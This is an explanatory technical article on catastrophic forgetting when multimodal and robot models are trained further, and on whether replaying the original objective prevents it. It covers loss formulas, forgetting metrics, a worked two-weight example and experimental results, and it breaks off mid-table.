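# Catastrophic forgetting in continued pre-training of multimodal models, and whether keeping the original objective prevents it

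## Multimodal models, their training objectives and what forgetting means

Catastrophic forgetting is the abrupt loss of a neural network's earlier abilities when it learns something new. A multimodal model is a network that works with more than one kind of data, usually images and text. Pre-training, the long first round of training on a large, general collection of data, is so expensive that developers seldom repeat it for a new purpose. Instead, they train an existing model further, for example on medical images or recordings of a robot arm. The model improves at the new task but often gets worse at earlier ones. One remedy is to keep training on the original objective while the model learns the new task. Researchers disagree about how much this helps and whether it is necessary.

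Psychologists were the first to describe catastrophic forgetting. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on 17 single-digit sums containing a one until it answered them all correctly, then trained it on 17 sums containing a two. After one round of training on the second set, the network could no longer answer the first set properly. It even did badly on 2 + 1 and 1 + 2, which were in both sets. Changing the number of hidden units, changing the learning rate and freezing connections did not solve the problem satisfactorily. In a second experiment, the network readily learned two lists of paired items when trained on both together, but forgot nearly all of the first list when trained on the second afterwards. Roger Ratcliff found the same effect in 1990 in models of recognition memory, in both large and small networks.

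Since joint training worked, the obvious remedy was to bring back some of the old material. Anthony Robins studied this in 1995 as rehearsal, along with pseudo-rehearsal, a variant that trains the network on substitutes when the old material is no longer available. Rehearsal is now called replay, or co-training in robotics papers, and means mixing data of the original kind into the new training. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) describes it as the most widely adopted defence against forgetting when developers adapt a model to a new domain.

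### Three families of model and their losses

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are on a batch of examples. The abilities a model can forget depend on the loss it was originally trained with. The evidence on forgetting comes from three families of models, each originally trained with a different kind of loss.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, introduced CLIP, the best-known contrastive model. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, an encoder being a network that turns its input into a vector. Training moves the vectors of an image and its own caption together and those of mismatched pairs apart. Take a batch of $N$ pairs with image vectors $u_i$ and text vectors $v_i$, all scaled to length one. The image half of the loss, in the form that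 *VeCLIP* (2023) gives, is then

$$L_I = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(u_i \cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp(u_i \cdot v_k/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is a learned scaling factor. The text half, $L_T$, exchanges the roles of image and text, and the full loss is $(L_I + L_T)/2$. Each term is small when an image lies closer to its own caption than to the other $N-1$ captions in the batch. Such a model can sort images zero-shot, meaning without any training examples for the task: the user writes each category as a short caption and picks the one nearest to the image. The batch is part of the exercise here. Someone who continues CLIP's training with 64 pairs at a time instead of tens of thousands keeps the formula and makes the problem much easier.

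Other image-text models add layers that process the image and the text jointly, and train them with further losses. In image-text matching the model receives a pair and outputs a probability $p$ that the two belong together. With $y = 1$ for a true pair and $y = 0$ for a false one,

$$L_{\text{match}} = -\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right].$$

In masked modelling the developers hide some of the words, typically 15 percent, and the model fills them in from the remaining words and the image. If $M$ is the set of hidden positions,

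$$L_{\text{mask}} = -\sum_{j \in M} \log p(w_j \mid \text{visible words, image}).$$

A variant hides parts of the image. Li, Selvaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Align before Fuse*, simply added the contrastive, matching and masked-word losses together. They also made the matching task harder by choosing false captions that the contrastive score rated as similar to the image. Dou, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Training End-to-End Vision-and-Language Transformers*, listed 19 models of that period, which used 11 different combinations of losses between them.

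"The original objective" differs between models and can change during pre-training. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) trained a contrastive model with a sigmoid loss, which treats every image-text combination in the batch as a separate yes-or-no decision, and a captioning loss of equal weight. For the last fifth of training, they added two losses on the image encoder. They released the model without the decoder that produced the captions, so an outsider who wanted to continue with the whole original objective would first have to train a new decoder.

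The second family, vision-language models, joins an image encoder to a language model and answers in text. Its loss is next-token prediction, a token being a word or piece of a word:

$$L_{\text{next}} = -\sum_{i} \log p(x_i \mid \text{image}, \text{instruction}, x_{<i}),$$

where $x_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before position $i$. Captioning is the case in which the text to be predicted is a caption. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built the much-copied model LLaVA in this way. They took CLIP's image encoder and an existing language model, Vicuna, placed a single trainable matrix between them to translate image features into the language model's input space, and computed the loss only on the answers.

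Robot models start from a vision-language model and learn to output movements. Papers call them vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Their losses differ more than those of the other families, and the differences matter for forgetting. *Benchmarking Without Teaching* (2026) sets out the two main ones. OpenVLA divides each dimension of a movement into bins, represents every bin by a token and predicts the tokens one after another, so that $L_{\text{next}}$ carries over unchanged. SmolVLA and π0 use flow matching instead. There the developers blend a recorded stretch of movement $A$ with random noise $\eta$ to get $A^t = (1-t)A + t\eta$, for a random $t$ between 0 and 1, and the network $v_\theta$ learns the direction that leads from movement to noise:

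$$L_{\text{flow}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\eta}\,\lVert v_\theta(A^t, t, o) - (\eta - A)\rVert^2,$$

with $o$ for the camera images, the instruction and whatever else the robot observes. In use, the robot starts from pure noise and follows the learned directions backwards to a movement. A plainer choice is regression: in *VLM4VLA* (2026) a small head outputs the movement directly, and a Huber loss, a squared error that grows only linearly for large misses, scores its position. (The head is the output part attached to a network for one kind of prediction. The backbone is the shared body beneath it.)

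### What "keeping the original objective" can mean

"Keeping the original objective" can mean applying the same loss formula to new data, or continuing to apply it to data like the model's pre-training data, which amounts to replay. The formula alone is better called the "original loss", and the formula together with its data the "original objective".

In LLaVA, Liu and colleagues tune the language model with its "original auto-regressive training objective", but on 158,000 conversations, descriptions and reasoning exercises about images, with none of its original training text. OpenVLA also keeps the original loss but applies it to action tokens, which are even less like that text. For image retrieval, Li and colleagues train on the new dataset with two of their three original losses, contrastive and matching, and drop masked-word prediction. Segal, Bogin and Berant (2022), in *Training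 Vision-Language Models with Less Bimodal Supervision*, change both the loss and the data. After pre-training with matching and masked-word prediction, they attach a new classification head and train the whole network only on the correct answers.

Robot models can also combine an entirely new loss with the original objective. In the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026), the flow-matching loss updates both the backbone and the action head, while the backbone continues to train on next-token prediction with image-text samples. Evaluating a claim that the original objective protects a model, or fails to, therefore requires checking which of these set-ups the experiment used.

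Continued pre-training is further training of a pre-trained model on a large new dataset, before any final tuning for a particular use. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of language models, adds that the new text is unlabelled and often from another domain, and that the training aims partly to preserve the model's general abilities. Fine-tuning usually uses a smaller, more specific dataset and has a particular purpose. *ReCoLoRA* (2026) distinguishes continued pre-training, which updates facts, domains or languages, from instruction tuning, which updates tasks and skills.

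Papers do not keep to these definitions. Tschannen and colleagues call training on 4 billion further examples, a tenth of the main run, a "short fine-tuning stage". Liu and colleagues use "pre-training" for a pass over 595,000 image-text pairs that updates only the connecting matrix. The language model cannot forget anything during that stage because its weights stay fixed. *LabVLA* (2026) uses "pretraining" for teaching a finished vision-language model to predict action tokens, which is continued pre-training by the definition above. The amount of new data, the loss and the weights updated are a safer guide to the type of training than the label.

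### Measuring what a model has lost

The simplest measure of forgetting is a test score before the new training minus the score after it. *Estimating and Orthogonalizing Unknown Pre-training Gradients for Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) uses this measure with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge for language models. If $A_0$ is the original model's accuracy and $A_T$ is its accuracy after the last new task, forgetting is $A_0 - A_T$. Retention is the share of the earlier score that remains, and as a percentage it can overstate how much ability the model has kept. On an exam with four options, a model that falls from 60 percent to 25 percent has retained over 40 percent of its score but does no better than random guessing.

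Work on continual learning, where a model meets a series of tasks one by one, uses a related formula. *Attention-Spectrum Regularization for Replay-Free Continual Multimodal LLMs* (2026) gives it for $M$ tasks as

$$AF = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{t=1}^{M-1}\left(m_t^{\max} - m_{M,t}\right),$$

the best score the model ever had on each task less its score at the end, averaged over all tasks but the last. The last drops out because the model has had no time to forget it. This number covers only the tasks in the series. A model could hold on to all of them, score zero, and still have lost half of what pre-training taught it. *Model-Dowser* (2026) accordingly treats forgetting across a sequence and forgetting after one round of fine-tuning as separate problems. The latter is closer to continued pre-training.

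Test scores are coarse, and a second kind of measure works with the loss itself, on held-out data that the model never trains on. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, a study of text-only training, compute for each source $o$ of general data the loss $\ell_\theta(o)$ of the new model and the loss $\ell_{\theta_0}(o)$ of the old one, and define

$$F_{\text{val}} = \sum_o w_o \max\left(0,\; \ell_\theta(o) - \ell_{\theta_0}(o)\right),$$

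where $w_o$ is the source's share of the corpus. Cutting off at zero keeps an improvement in, say, computer code from hiding a decline in mathematics. It also means that chance fluctuations can only add to the total. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) takes the best past loss as its reference instead of the starting one, and subtracts in the opposite order, so that forgetting comes out negative.

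Held-out loss is an imperfect measure of whether a model has lost a skill, because it averages over every token, most of which have little to do with solving a given problem, and covers only what the held-out data contain. Thede and colleagues therefore also report task scores for factual knowledge, reasoning, common sense and multilingual ability.

These numbers mean little without a measure of what the model learned, because a model that learned nothing new would have forgotten nothing. A fair comparison plots forgetting against gain on the target task, and one method beats another if it does better on either measure without doing worse on the other. In several experiments in *Forgetting in Language Models*, also with text-only models, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) make the comparison fair by training every model to the same loss on the new data before measuring how much each has forgotten.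 They also express forgetting in terms of pre-training tokens, so a model at 90 percent is as good on the old data as if it had been pre-trained on 10 percent fewer tokens.

### Replay, its weight and the alternatives

Most forms of replay fit one equation,

$$L = L_{\text{target}} + \lambda L_{\text{replay}},$$

in which $L_{\text{target}}$ is the loss on the new task, $L_{\text{replay}}$ a loss on old data and $\lambda$ a weight that the developer picks. The old data may be the real thing. Where the pre-training collection is secret or lost, developers turn to proxy replay, with substitute data of a similar sort, or to self-generated replay, with samples drawn from the model before the new training starts.

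The weight $\lambda$ differs from the replay fraction, which is the share of training steps or tokens that go to old data. If a developer mixes old and new examples into one batch, with a fraction $r$ of old ones, and averages the loss over all tokens, the result is $(1-r)L_{\text{target}} + rL_{\text{replay}}$. On average, this moves the model's weights in the same direction as the equation above with $\lambda = r/(1-r)$. Ten percent replay then corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 0.11. A $\lambda$ of 10, which Marek and colleagues use as a strong setting, corresponds to about 91 percent replay.

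Raising $\lambda$ and raising the fraction of old data are equivalent only on average. In most of their experiments, Marek and colleagues draw one batch of new data and one of old data for each step. If the batches are equally large, half of the tokens are replayed whatever $\lambda$ is. Raising $\lambda$ gives the same old examples more weight without adding computation, whereas raising the fraction adds old examples, which either displace new ones or lengthen training.

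The weight $\lambda$ is also harder to interpret when the two losses have different units. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* sets $\lambda = 0.1$ for its next-token loss, alongside a squared error on robot movements. This weight does not measure how much image-text data the model trained on, and it is not comparable to a weight of 0.1 between two text losses.

$L_{\text{replay}}$ can be the original loss, or it can be a KL penalty, which grows as the new model's output probabilities move away from the old model's. For each position in the replay text, with $v$ running over all possible next tokens, the penalty is

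$$\sum_v p_{\text{old}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}(v)}{p_{\text{new}}(v)}.$$

The KL penalty fits a definition of forgetting that Marek and colleagues adopt, a change in the model's outputs on earlier data. They show that on text the old model wrote, the next-token loss and the KL penalty have the same gradient on average, but the penalty is less noisy because it uses the whole distribution instead of one sampled token. On substitute data, however, the next-token loss trains the model to fit the substitute text, whereas the KL penalty reaches its minimum of zero when the model's predictions have not changed.

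Two other common tools need no old data. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains a small addition to it, so that the layer computes with $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices with few entries. Model merging happens after the training is over. The developer averages the old weights $\theta_0$ and the new weights $\theta_A$,

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_A,$$

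and chooses $\alpha$ to suit. Thede and colleagues tried 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which gave them four points between the old model and the new one from a single training run.

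## Why the target score can rise while the original objective gets worse

When a developer continues training on robot movements alone, the training loss has no term for captioning photographs. Training therefore treats an update that improves the movements the same way whether or not it damages the captions. Whether the original loss rises depends on the direction in which the new task moves the weights and on how sensitive the original loss is to changes in that direction.

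### Slope, curvature and distance

A standard approximation makes this precise. Let $\theta_0$ be the pre-trained weights, $\delta$ the change that the new training makes to them, and $L_{\text{old}}$ the original loss on old data. For small $\delta$,

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta_0+\delta) - L_{\text{old}}(\theta_0) \approx g^\top\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\delta.$$

The vector $g$ is the gradient of the old loss at $\theta_0$. The matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives, which describe how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If pre-training ran until the old loss reached a minimum, $g$ is zero, so the first term vanishes and the damage is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$. This quantity cannot be negative, because at a minimum the loss curves upwards or stays flat in every direction.

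Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, applied this expansion to forgetting and derived a bound from it. The damage is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_{\max}\lVert\delta\rVert^2$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the curvature in the sharpest direction. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, a study of text-only language models, write the damage itself as

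$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2\,\kappa(\delta), \qquad \kappa(\delta) = \frac{\delta^\top H\delta}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2},$$

which is half the squared distance that the weights travel, times the curvature in the direction of travel. Two models can therefore move equally far from the same starting point and forget very different amounts.

### A worked example

An example with two weights, $x$ and $y$, shows the consequences. The old loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(10x^2 + 0.1y^2)$, which has its minimum at $(0, 0)$ and a hundred times more curvature in $x$ than in $y$. The new loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(x + y - 1)^2$, which is zero wherever $x$ and $y$ add up to one. Training starts at the old minimum.

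The new loss slopes equally in both weights, so training on it alone raises $x$ and $y$ at the same rate until they reach $(0.5, 0.5)$. The new loss is then 0, but the old loss has risen from 0 to 1.26, nearly all of it because of $x$. The new loss is 0 wherever $x + y = 1$, including at $(0.01, 0.99)$, where the old loss is only 0.05. Training on the new loss alone misses this point because it goes straight to the nearest solution, and the new loss is 0 at all of them.

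We can see why by adding the old loss with a weight $\lambda$. The slope of the combined loss is zero where $10\lambda x = 0.1\lambda y = 1 - x - y$, so $y$ is 100 times as large as $x$.

| Training | Ends near | New loss | Old loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| New loss alone | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 1.26 |
| Old loss added, $\lambda = 0.1$ | (0.010, 0.980) | 0.00005 | 0.049 |
| Old loss added, $\lambda = 1$ | (0.009, 0.901) | 0.004 | 0.041 |
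| Old loss added, $\lambda = 10$ | (0.005, 0.498) | 0.124 | 0.012 |

In joint training with $\lambda = 1$, the weights move further than in plain training (0.90 against 0.71), but the damage is about a thirtieth as large because the curvature in the direction they move is 0.10 rather than 5.05. Mirzadeh's bound uses only the distance and the curvature in the sharpest direction, so it would rank the two runs in the wrong order, allowing damage of up to 2.5 for plain training and 4.1 for joint training.

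A smaller learning rate would not change the result here, because the path to $(0.5, 0.5)$ is a straight line and short steps follow it as well as long ones. In real networks, which are less simple, Marek and colleagues find that low learning rates do reduce forgetting. Limiting which weights may change can help a great deal, provided the developer picks the right ones. Training ends at $(0, 1)$ with an old loss of 0.05 if only $y$ may move, but at $(1, 0)$ with an old loss of 5 if only $x$ may move. *PLATE* (2026) generalises this by defining a restricted curvature for any family of permitted updates, which is the largest curvature in any direction the family contains. It recommends families that exclude the sharp directions. In a large network, however, restricted curvature is generally intractable to compute and hard to estimate reliably without old data.

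### How far the approximation holds

The argument assumes that the old loss has no slope left and that the weights stay close enough to $\theta_0$ for a quadratic to describe that loss. In *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, Kwapong (2026) tested the slope assumption on small image classifiers. Each network learned to tell two classes apart, then learned another pair, and Kwapong estimated the slope and curvature terms separately after 20 steps on the new pair. In three set-ups where the networks had averaged 97 to 99 percent accuracy on the old task, the slope term made up 10 to 35 percent of the sum of the two terms' absolute values. In a small convolutional network that had reached only 78 percent, its share was as high as 57 percent, and the slope was a better predictor than the curvature of which runs would forget most.

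If the old loss still has a slope and the new task happens to push the weights downhill on it, the old loss falls, so a half-learned skill may improve as a by-product. Watts and colleagues leave the slope out because, they argue, language models pre-train for so many steps that it becomes small. They compared the quadratic forecast with the actual rise in pre-training loss after fine-tuning 60-million-parameter models on computer code. The forecast was close when the fine-tuning learning rate was small or the pre-training was short. Otherwise it was usually too high, so it works better as a rough upper limit on the damage than as a prediction.

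If the curvature at $\theta_0$ were all that mattered, developers could store it and throw the old data away. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) comes close to this by storing an estimate of each weight's importance and penalising changes to the weight in proportion to it. With exact curvatures, EWC would reproduce the joint solution in the worked example, but on real robot models it performs far worse than replay. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports experiments in which two robot models with about three billion parameters each, π0 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.5, learned ten tasks in a row. Forgetting was measured as the average fall in a task's success rate while the model learned later ones. On tasks of putting groceries in a basket, the fall without any protection was 70 percentage points for π0 and 75 for GR00T.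 It was 61 and 77 with EWC, and about zero for both models with replay of stored demonstrations.

Kwapong's experiments suggest why a stored summary of the old task falls short. The summary consisted of the old task's last gradient and its 20 sharpest directions. Kwapong used it to compute a warning signal early in the new training, then checked how well the signal ranked the runs by eventual forgetting. On features from a pre-trained image network, the rank correlation was 0.76 when forgetting was slow and 0.46 when it was fast. Storing 100 directions instead of 20 raised the correlation for fast forgetting only to 0.49. The summary described the old loss near the weights where the old task ended, and in fast forgetting the weights leave that region within a few steps. Replay avoids this problem because it recomputes the old loss at the current weights.

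### When no cheap solution exists

Joint training sacrifices little on either task in the worked example because the old loss hardly depends on $y$. Suppose instead that the old task needs both weights equally, with an old loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}(10x^2 + 10y^2)$. Among the points where the new loss is zero, the old loss is now lowest at $(0.5, 0.5)$, where it is 2.5. Adding the old loss with weight 1 ends near $(0.083, 0.083)$. The old loss there is only 0.07, but the new loss has fallen only from 0.5 to 0.35. Replay still protects the old skill, but it prevents most of the new learning.

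Marek and colleagues produced the same situation in small text-only language models. They cite estimates that such networks can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a model with 6 million parameters could store 1.5 to 3 megabytes. They pre-trained a model of this size on 100 billion tokens, or about 17,000 per parameter. Training on 7 to 20 tokens per parameter makes the most efficient use of a fixed amount of compute, but developers who want a small model that is cheap to run use as many as 60,000.

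Marek and colleagues first trained small models on mixtures of English and Spanish until the loss stopped improving. Changing the share of Spanish then lowered the loss in one language and raised it in the other. This is the most direct evidence for a limit on capacity, because the models trained on both languages throughout and had no earlier stage to forget. The researchers then took one model pre-trained on 20 tokens per parameter and another pre-trained on 17,000, and trained both further on Spanish with a KL penalty on text the models had generated themselves. The lightly trained model improved in Spanish without getting worse in English, but the saturated model got worse in English as it improved in Spanish. Changing the weight of the penalty only changed how much worse its English became for a given improvement in Spanish.

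Marek and colleagues also varied the length of pre-training in models with 6 million parameters, and varied model size at a fixed pre-training loss. They then trained each model on Spanish until it reached a target loss or had gone through the data 100 times. Under a weak penalty, every model reached the target but forgot a great deal. Under a strong penalty, the small and heavily trained models failed to reach it, while larger models reached it with less forgetting. When the researchers switched from general web text to mathematics, larger models again forgot less than smaller ones at the same pre-training loss, but replay made much more difference than size. Most of these tests used models of at most 46 million parameters, and the researchers inferred spare capacity from size and pre-training loss without measuring the stored information directly.

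Heavily trained models might forget more because they are fragile, as well as because they are short of room. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small language models. The noise worsened predictions on ordinary web text more in models that had pre-trained for longer. Since noise contains nothing to learn, the damage came from greater fragility rather than from making room for new knowledge. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage after longer pre-training. The two explanations overlap, because using every weight may make a network fragile.

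Watts and colleagues come closest to separating the effect of capacity from that of the shape of the loss. They compared models of the same size, pre-trained on the same number of tokens, with and without sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that lowers the worst loss within a small radius of the current weights and so favours flat regions. After a 60-million-parameter model was fine-tuned on code, its loss on the old data had risen by 0.5 with ordinary pre-training and by 0.1 with sharpness-aware minimisation, at the same loss on the new data. The flatter models also forgot less than ordinary models with the same pre-training loss. In a one-billion-parameter model, using the method for only the last 50 billion tokens of pre-training reduced forgetting by 31 percent after fine-tuning on one set of mathematics problems and by 22 percent after another. Size and token count cannot account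 for these gaps. Capacity limits how well a model can do on the old and new data together, and the shape of the loss affects how close ordinary fine-tuning comes to that limit.

Springer and colleagues also took versions of OLMo-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, from different stages of its pre-training and turned each into a vision-language model with the LLaVA recipe. The longer the language model had pre-trained, the better the finished model scored on vision-language tasks and the more it lost on text benchmarks. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense, the later versions lost so much that they ended below earlier ones. A developer who looked only at the vision-language score would have seen steady progress. The versions came from a single run in which the learning rate was changing, so they differed in more than the length of pre-training. OLMo-7B showed no such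 reversal after up to 3 trillion tokens, but that doesn't rule out length as the cause, because it had seen only about 430 tokens per parameter by then, against 3,000 for the smaller model.

There is less evidence on size for robot models. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* compares versions of π0 trained from scratch, all with replay. In the smallest, with 17 million parameters for language and action and about half a million for vision, the success rate on earlier tasks fell by 11 points on average. In the largest, with 250 million and 400 million respectively, it rose by 5 points. However, π0 trained from scratch succeeded less often than the pre-trained version, so its success rate had less room to fall. Size alone offered little protection, since the falls of 70 and 75 points without replay occurred in models several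 times larger.

### Shared features, different heads

So far we have treated the original loss as a measure of everything the model could do before, but the original loss and a downstream skill often depend on different heads applied to a shared backbone. If $f_\theta$ is the backbone, the original loss depends on $h_{\text{old}}(f_\theta(\cdot))$ and the skill on $h_{\text{skill}}(f_\theta(\cdot))$. Damage to a feature that both heads use will hurt both the original loss and the skill. Damage to one head, or to a feature that only one head uses, hurts only one of them.

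In GR00T, an extreme case, the vision and language parts stayed frozen while the model learned the ten tasks, so the whole 75-point fall came from the part that generates movements. Even the output layer alone can make a large difference. In Kwapong's classifiers, accuracy on the earlier pair of handwritten digits fell by 35 points on average when successive tasks shared the same two outputs, but by 1.3 when each task had two outputs of its own. The original loss can also get worse, or disappear, without harming a skill. SigLIP 2, for example, works without its captioning decoder. Conversely, a vision-language model may fail a benchmark only because it no longer answers in the expected format.

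Adding a pre-training loss does not necessarily produce better features for a given skill. Dou and colleagues pre-trained an image-text model with masked-word prediction and image-text matching, then fine-tuned it to answer questions about pictures. It answered 74.98 percent correctly, more than when pre-trained with either loss alone. Adding a loss for filling in hidden parts of the image lowered the score to 74.01 or 74.21, depending on the implementation. In one version, the share of searches that ranked the right picture first fell from 66.1 to 59.8 percent. They suspected that the losses conflicted, or that image patches were too noisy to be worth reconstructing.

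Thiagarajan, Anirudh and Balaji (2026), in *What Transfers from Judging Grasps?*, found something similar in robotics. They trained a vision-language model further on various robot-related exercises, discarded the exercise format, and used the backbone to initialize a robot model. Without the extra training, the robot succeeded in 87.0 percent of trials on LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated manipulation tasks with altered cameras, lighting and other conditions. Training on questions about robot scenes brought success to 86.4 or 87.3 percent, depending on the dataset, and training to predict successful grasps brought it to 85.9 percent. Only training to grade good and bad grasps raised it noticeably, to 88.8 percent. Most of these differences are small, but they show that further training on a task that looks relevant can bring almost no benefit to the robot.

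The damage can also be limited to certain tasks. *Wiring Matters* (2026) describes a robot model with an extra head that predicts affordances, meaning where and how the robot can act on an object. It reports that when this head's gradient reached the backbone, average success was 7.6 points lower than without the head. Blocking the gradient raised success from 85.5 to 96.2 percent. Even with the harmful gradient, success stayed at 100 percent on tasks where the robot only had to recognise and reach a unique object. The losses fell on tasks that required the model to work out from the instruction which object or place was meant, so an average over only the easy tasks would have missed them.

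### The VLAct experiments with action heads

The clearest demonstration that a backbone can become tied to one head comes from *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), which introduces a robot backbone called VLAct. Its pilot study started from the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-4B, continued its pre-training on robot data with one kind of action head, then replaced the head with a new one and fine-tuned the model on the target tasks. The study used four kinds of head:

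- FAST compresses a stretch of movement into discrete tokens, which the model predicts one by one with the next-token loss.
- OFT is a small network that reads the whole stretch of movement off the backbone in one step and trains on the absolute error.
- PI generates movements by flow matching, in a separate module that draws on the backbone's features.
- GR00T, named after the Nvidia model, also uses flow matching but separates its movement module more strictly from the backbone.

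Pre-training with an OFT head raised later success with a fresh OFT head from 61.7 to 78.8 percent on RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. With a PI head, the same backbone reached only 55.1 percent, below the 60.5 percent that PI reached with the original Qwen model, which had no robot pre-training. The backbone also did poorly with a GR00T head. Testing it only with an OFT head would have shown the 17-point gain but missed the loss with PI.

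By contrast, a backbone pre-trained with FAST worked slightly better with a GR00T head than the original model did. But keeping the FAST head gave much worse results than using a head with continuous outputs, which *Beyond Data Scaling* attributes to the fine detail lost when movements are converted to tokens.

Using several heads during pre-training reduced the problem.

| Heads in robot pre-training | Success with a new PI head (%) |
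|---|---|
| No robot pre-training | 60.5 |
| OFT | 55.1 |
| OFT and GR00T | 63.1 |
| OFT, PI and GR00T | 77.0 |

The third row is the most informative because that pre-training did not include PI. The last row mostly reflects direct training with PI, since pre-training with PI alone already gave 75.4 percent. When the head stayed the same, training with all three heads also beat single-head training by 1.7 points for OFT, 1.6 for PI and 4.3 for GR00T.

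*Beyond Data Scaling* explains the results as a collapse of the backbone's features towards whatever the training head can use. It infers this from success rates, and it gives no error bars for the differences of 5.4 and 2.6 points between PI with and without the other heads' pre-training. The loss formula may matter less than how the head connects to the backbone. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* kept π0's architecture and replaced flow matching with a squared error. Success on one group of tasks went from 84 to 85 percent, and forgetting stayed within two points of zero. Both runs used replay and kept the same head between stages, so the result doesn't show whether a backbone trained with one formula would suit a head trained with the other.

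## The case for keeping the original objective in training

If the training loss has no term for a skill, the model keeps that skill only if training on the new task happens not to damage it. The surest way to protect the skill is therefore to keep a term for it in the loss. Most other remedies, such as lowering the learning rate or training only a few weights, limit how much the model changes without measuring the effect on old skills, whereas replay measures that effect at every step.

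The extra term also brings a guarantee. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights before training on $L_{\text{target}} + \lambda L_{\text{old}}$ and $\theta_{\text{end}}$ the weights afterwards. If the combined loss is no higher at the end than at the start, rearranging the terms gives

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta_{\text{end}}) - L_{\text{old}}(\theta_0) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(L_{\text{target}}(\theta_0) - L_{\text{target}}(\theta_{\text{end}})\right).$$

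If the old loss is kept in training with weight $\lambda$, it can rise by at most the drop in the new loss divided by $\lambda$. In the earlier example with two weights, training with $\lambda = 10$ lowered the new loss by 0.376, so the old loss could rise by no more than 0.038, and it rose by 0.012. Without the old term, $\lambda$ is zero and there is no such limit.

This guarantee covers only the loss on the old examples in the mix. Skills that those examples don't exercise are as likely to be forgotten as before, and a network that trains on a small store of old examples may memorise them while getting worse on others of the same kind. The guarantee also requires old data. Applying the original objective only to new data doesn't limit the loss on old examples, and several well-known models lost a great deal of their earlier ability when trained that way.

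### What language models lose when they learn to see

Google turned its PaLM language models into PaLM-E, a robot planner that takes in images and answers in text. According to *PaLM-E* (2023), the loss remained next-token prediction, but the data changed almost completely. One large collection of images with text made up 52 percent of the training mixture, robot data made up 9 percent, and plain text, all from Wikipedia, made up only 0.5 percent.

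The damage depended heavily on model size. On four tests that require the model to write its own answer, the average score of the smallest version, built on an 8-billion-parameter PaLM, fell from 32.4 to 4.1, a relative loss of 87.3 percent. The middle version, built on 62 billion parameters, fell from 47.8 to 18.4. The largest, built on 540 billion, fell only from 53.8 to 51.7, or 3.8 percent. On 17 tests of language understanding, the smallest version lost 15 percent and the largest gained 0.4 percent. The percentage losses on understanding are smaller partly because a model can score well above zero on many of those tests by guessing. On WinoGrande, which offers two answers to choose from, the smallest version fell from 68.3 to 55.3 percent, and guessing would score 50.

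No version of PaLM-E was trained without the Wikipedia text or with much more of it, so its results show how much one recipe lost but not whether more text would have prevented the loss. The largest version kept nearly all of its original performance with the same half a percent of text, which weighs against the view that replay is indispensable.

*VILA* (2023), which describes a vision-language model from Nvidia, comes closer to isolating the role of the data. The researchers continued pre-training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which scored 46.0 percent on the MMLU exam, on about 25 million images with different kinds of text. They then tuned each version on the same visual instructions. Training on short captions, which averaged 23 tokens per image, lowered the MMLU score to 28.8 percent, little better than the 25 percent expected from guessing. Training on whole web pages, in which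 images appear among running text, lowered it only to 40.7 percent. When the researchers kept only each image and its matching piece of text from those pages, the score was 32.4 percent.

All of these runs used next-token prediction. Llama 2 lost less of its language ability when the new text was more like its original training text, which fits the case for keeping the original objective. But the whole pages also contained more text per image than the captions or the cut-up pages, so the model trained on more text, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the amount of text from that of its form. Short captions also led to worse vision results, with an average of 51.1 on four visual tests, compared with 68.7 for whole pages.

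### Nine models built with the LLaVA recipe

In *Improving Multimodal Large Language Models Using Continual Learning* (2024), Srivastava, Harun and colleagues report the broadest survey of such losses. They applied the training recipe of LLaVA 1.5, the successor to LLaVA, to nine language models with 160 million to 7 billion parameters. After LLaVA's usual caption stage, which leaves the language model unchanged, they trained the language model and the connecting network together for one pass over about 665,000 examples.

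The researchers ran five language tests before and after training. They measured text generation with Lambada, which asks the model for the last word of a passage. They measured understanding with two sets of school science questions and two tests of working out what a word refers to. They combined the scores with a harmonic mean, which gives most weight to the weakest result. The table shows the change in points, with a minus sign where scores fell.

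| Language model | Parameters | Understanding | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million | −0.94 | −12.01 |
| Pythia | 410 million | +1.19 | −8.62 |
| Pythia | 1 billion | +1.63 | −4.95 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | −0.55 | −8.07 |
| Pythia, instruction-tuned | 1.4 billion | +1.20 | +1.01 |
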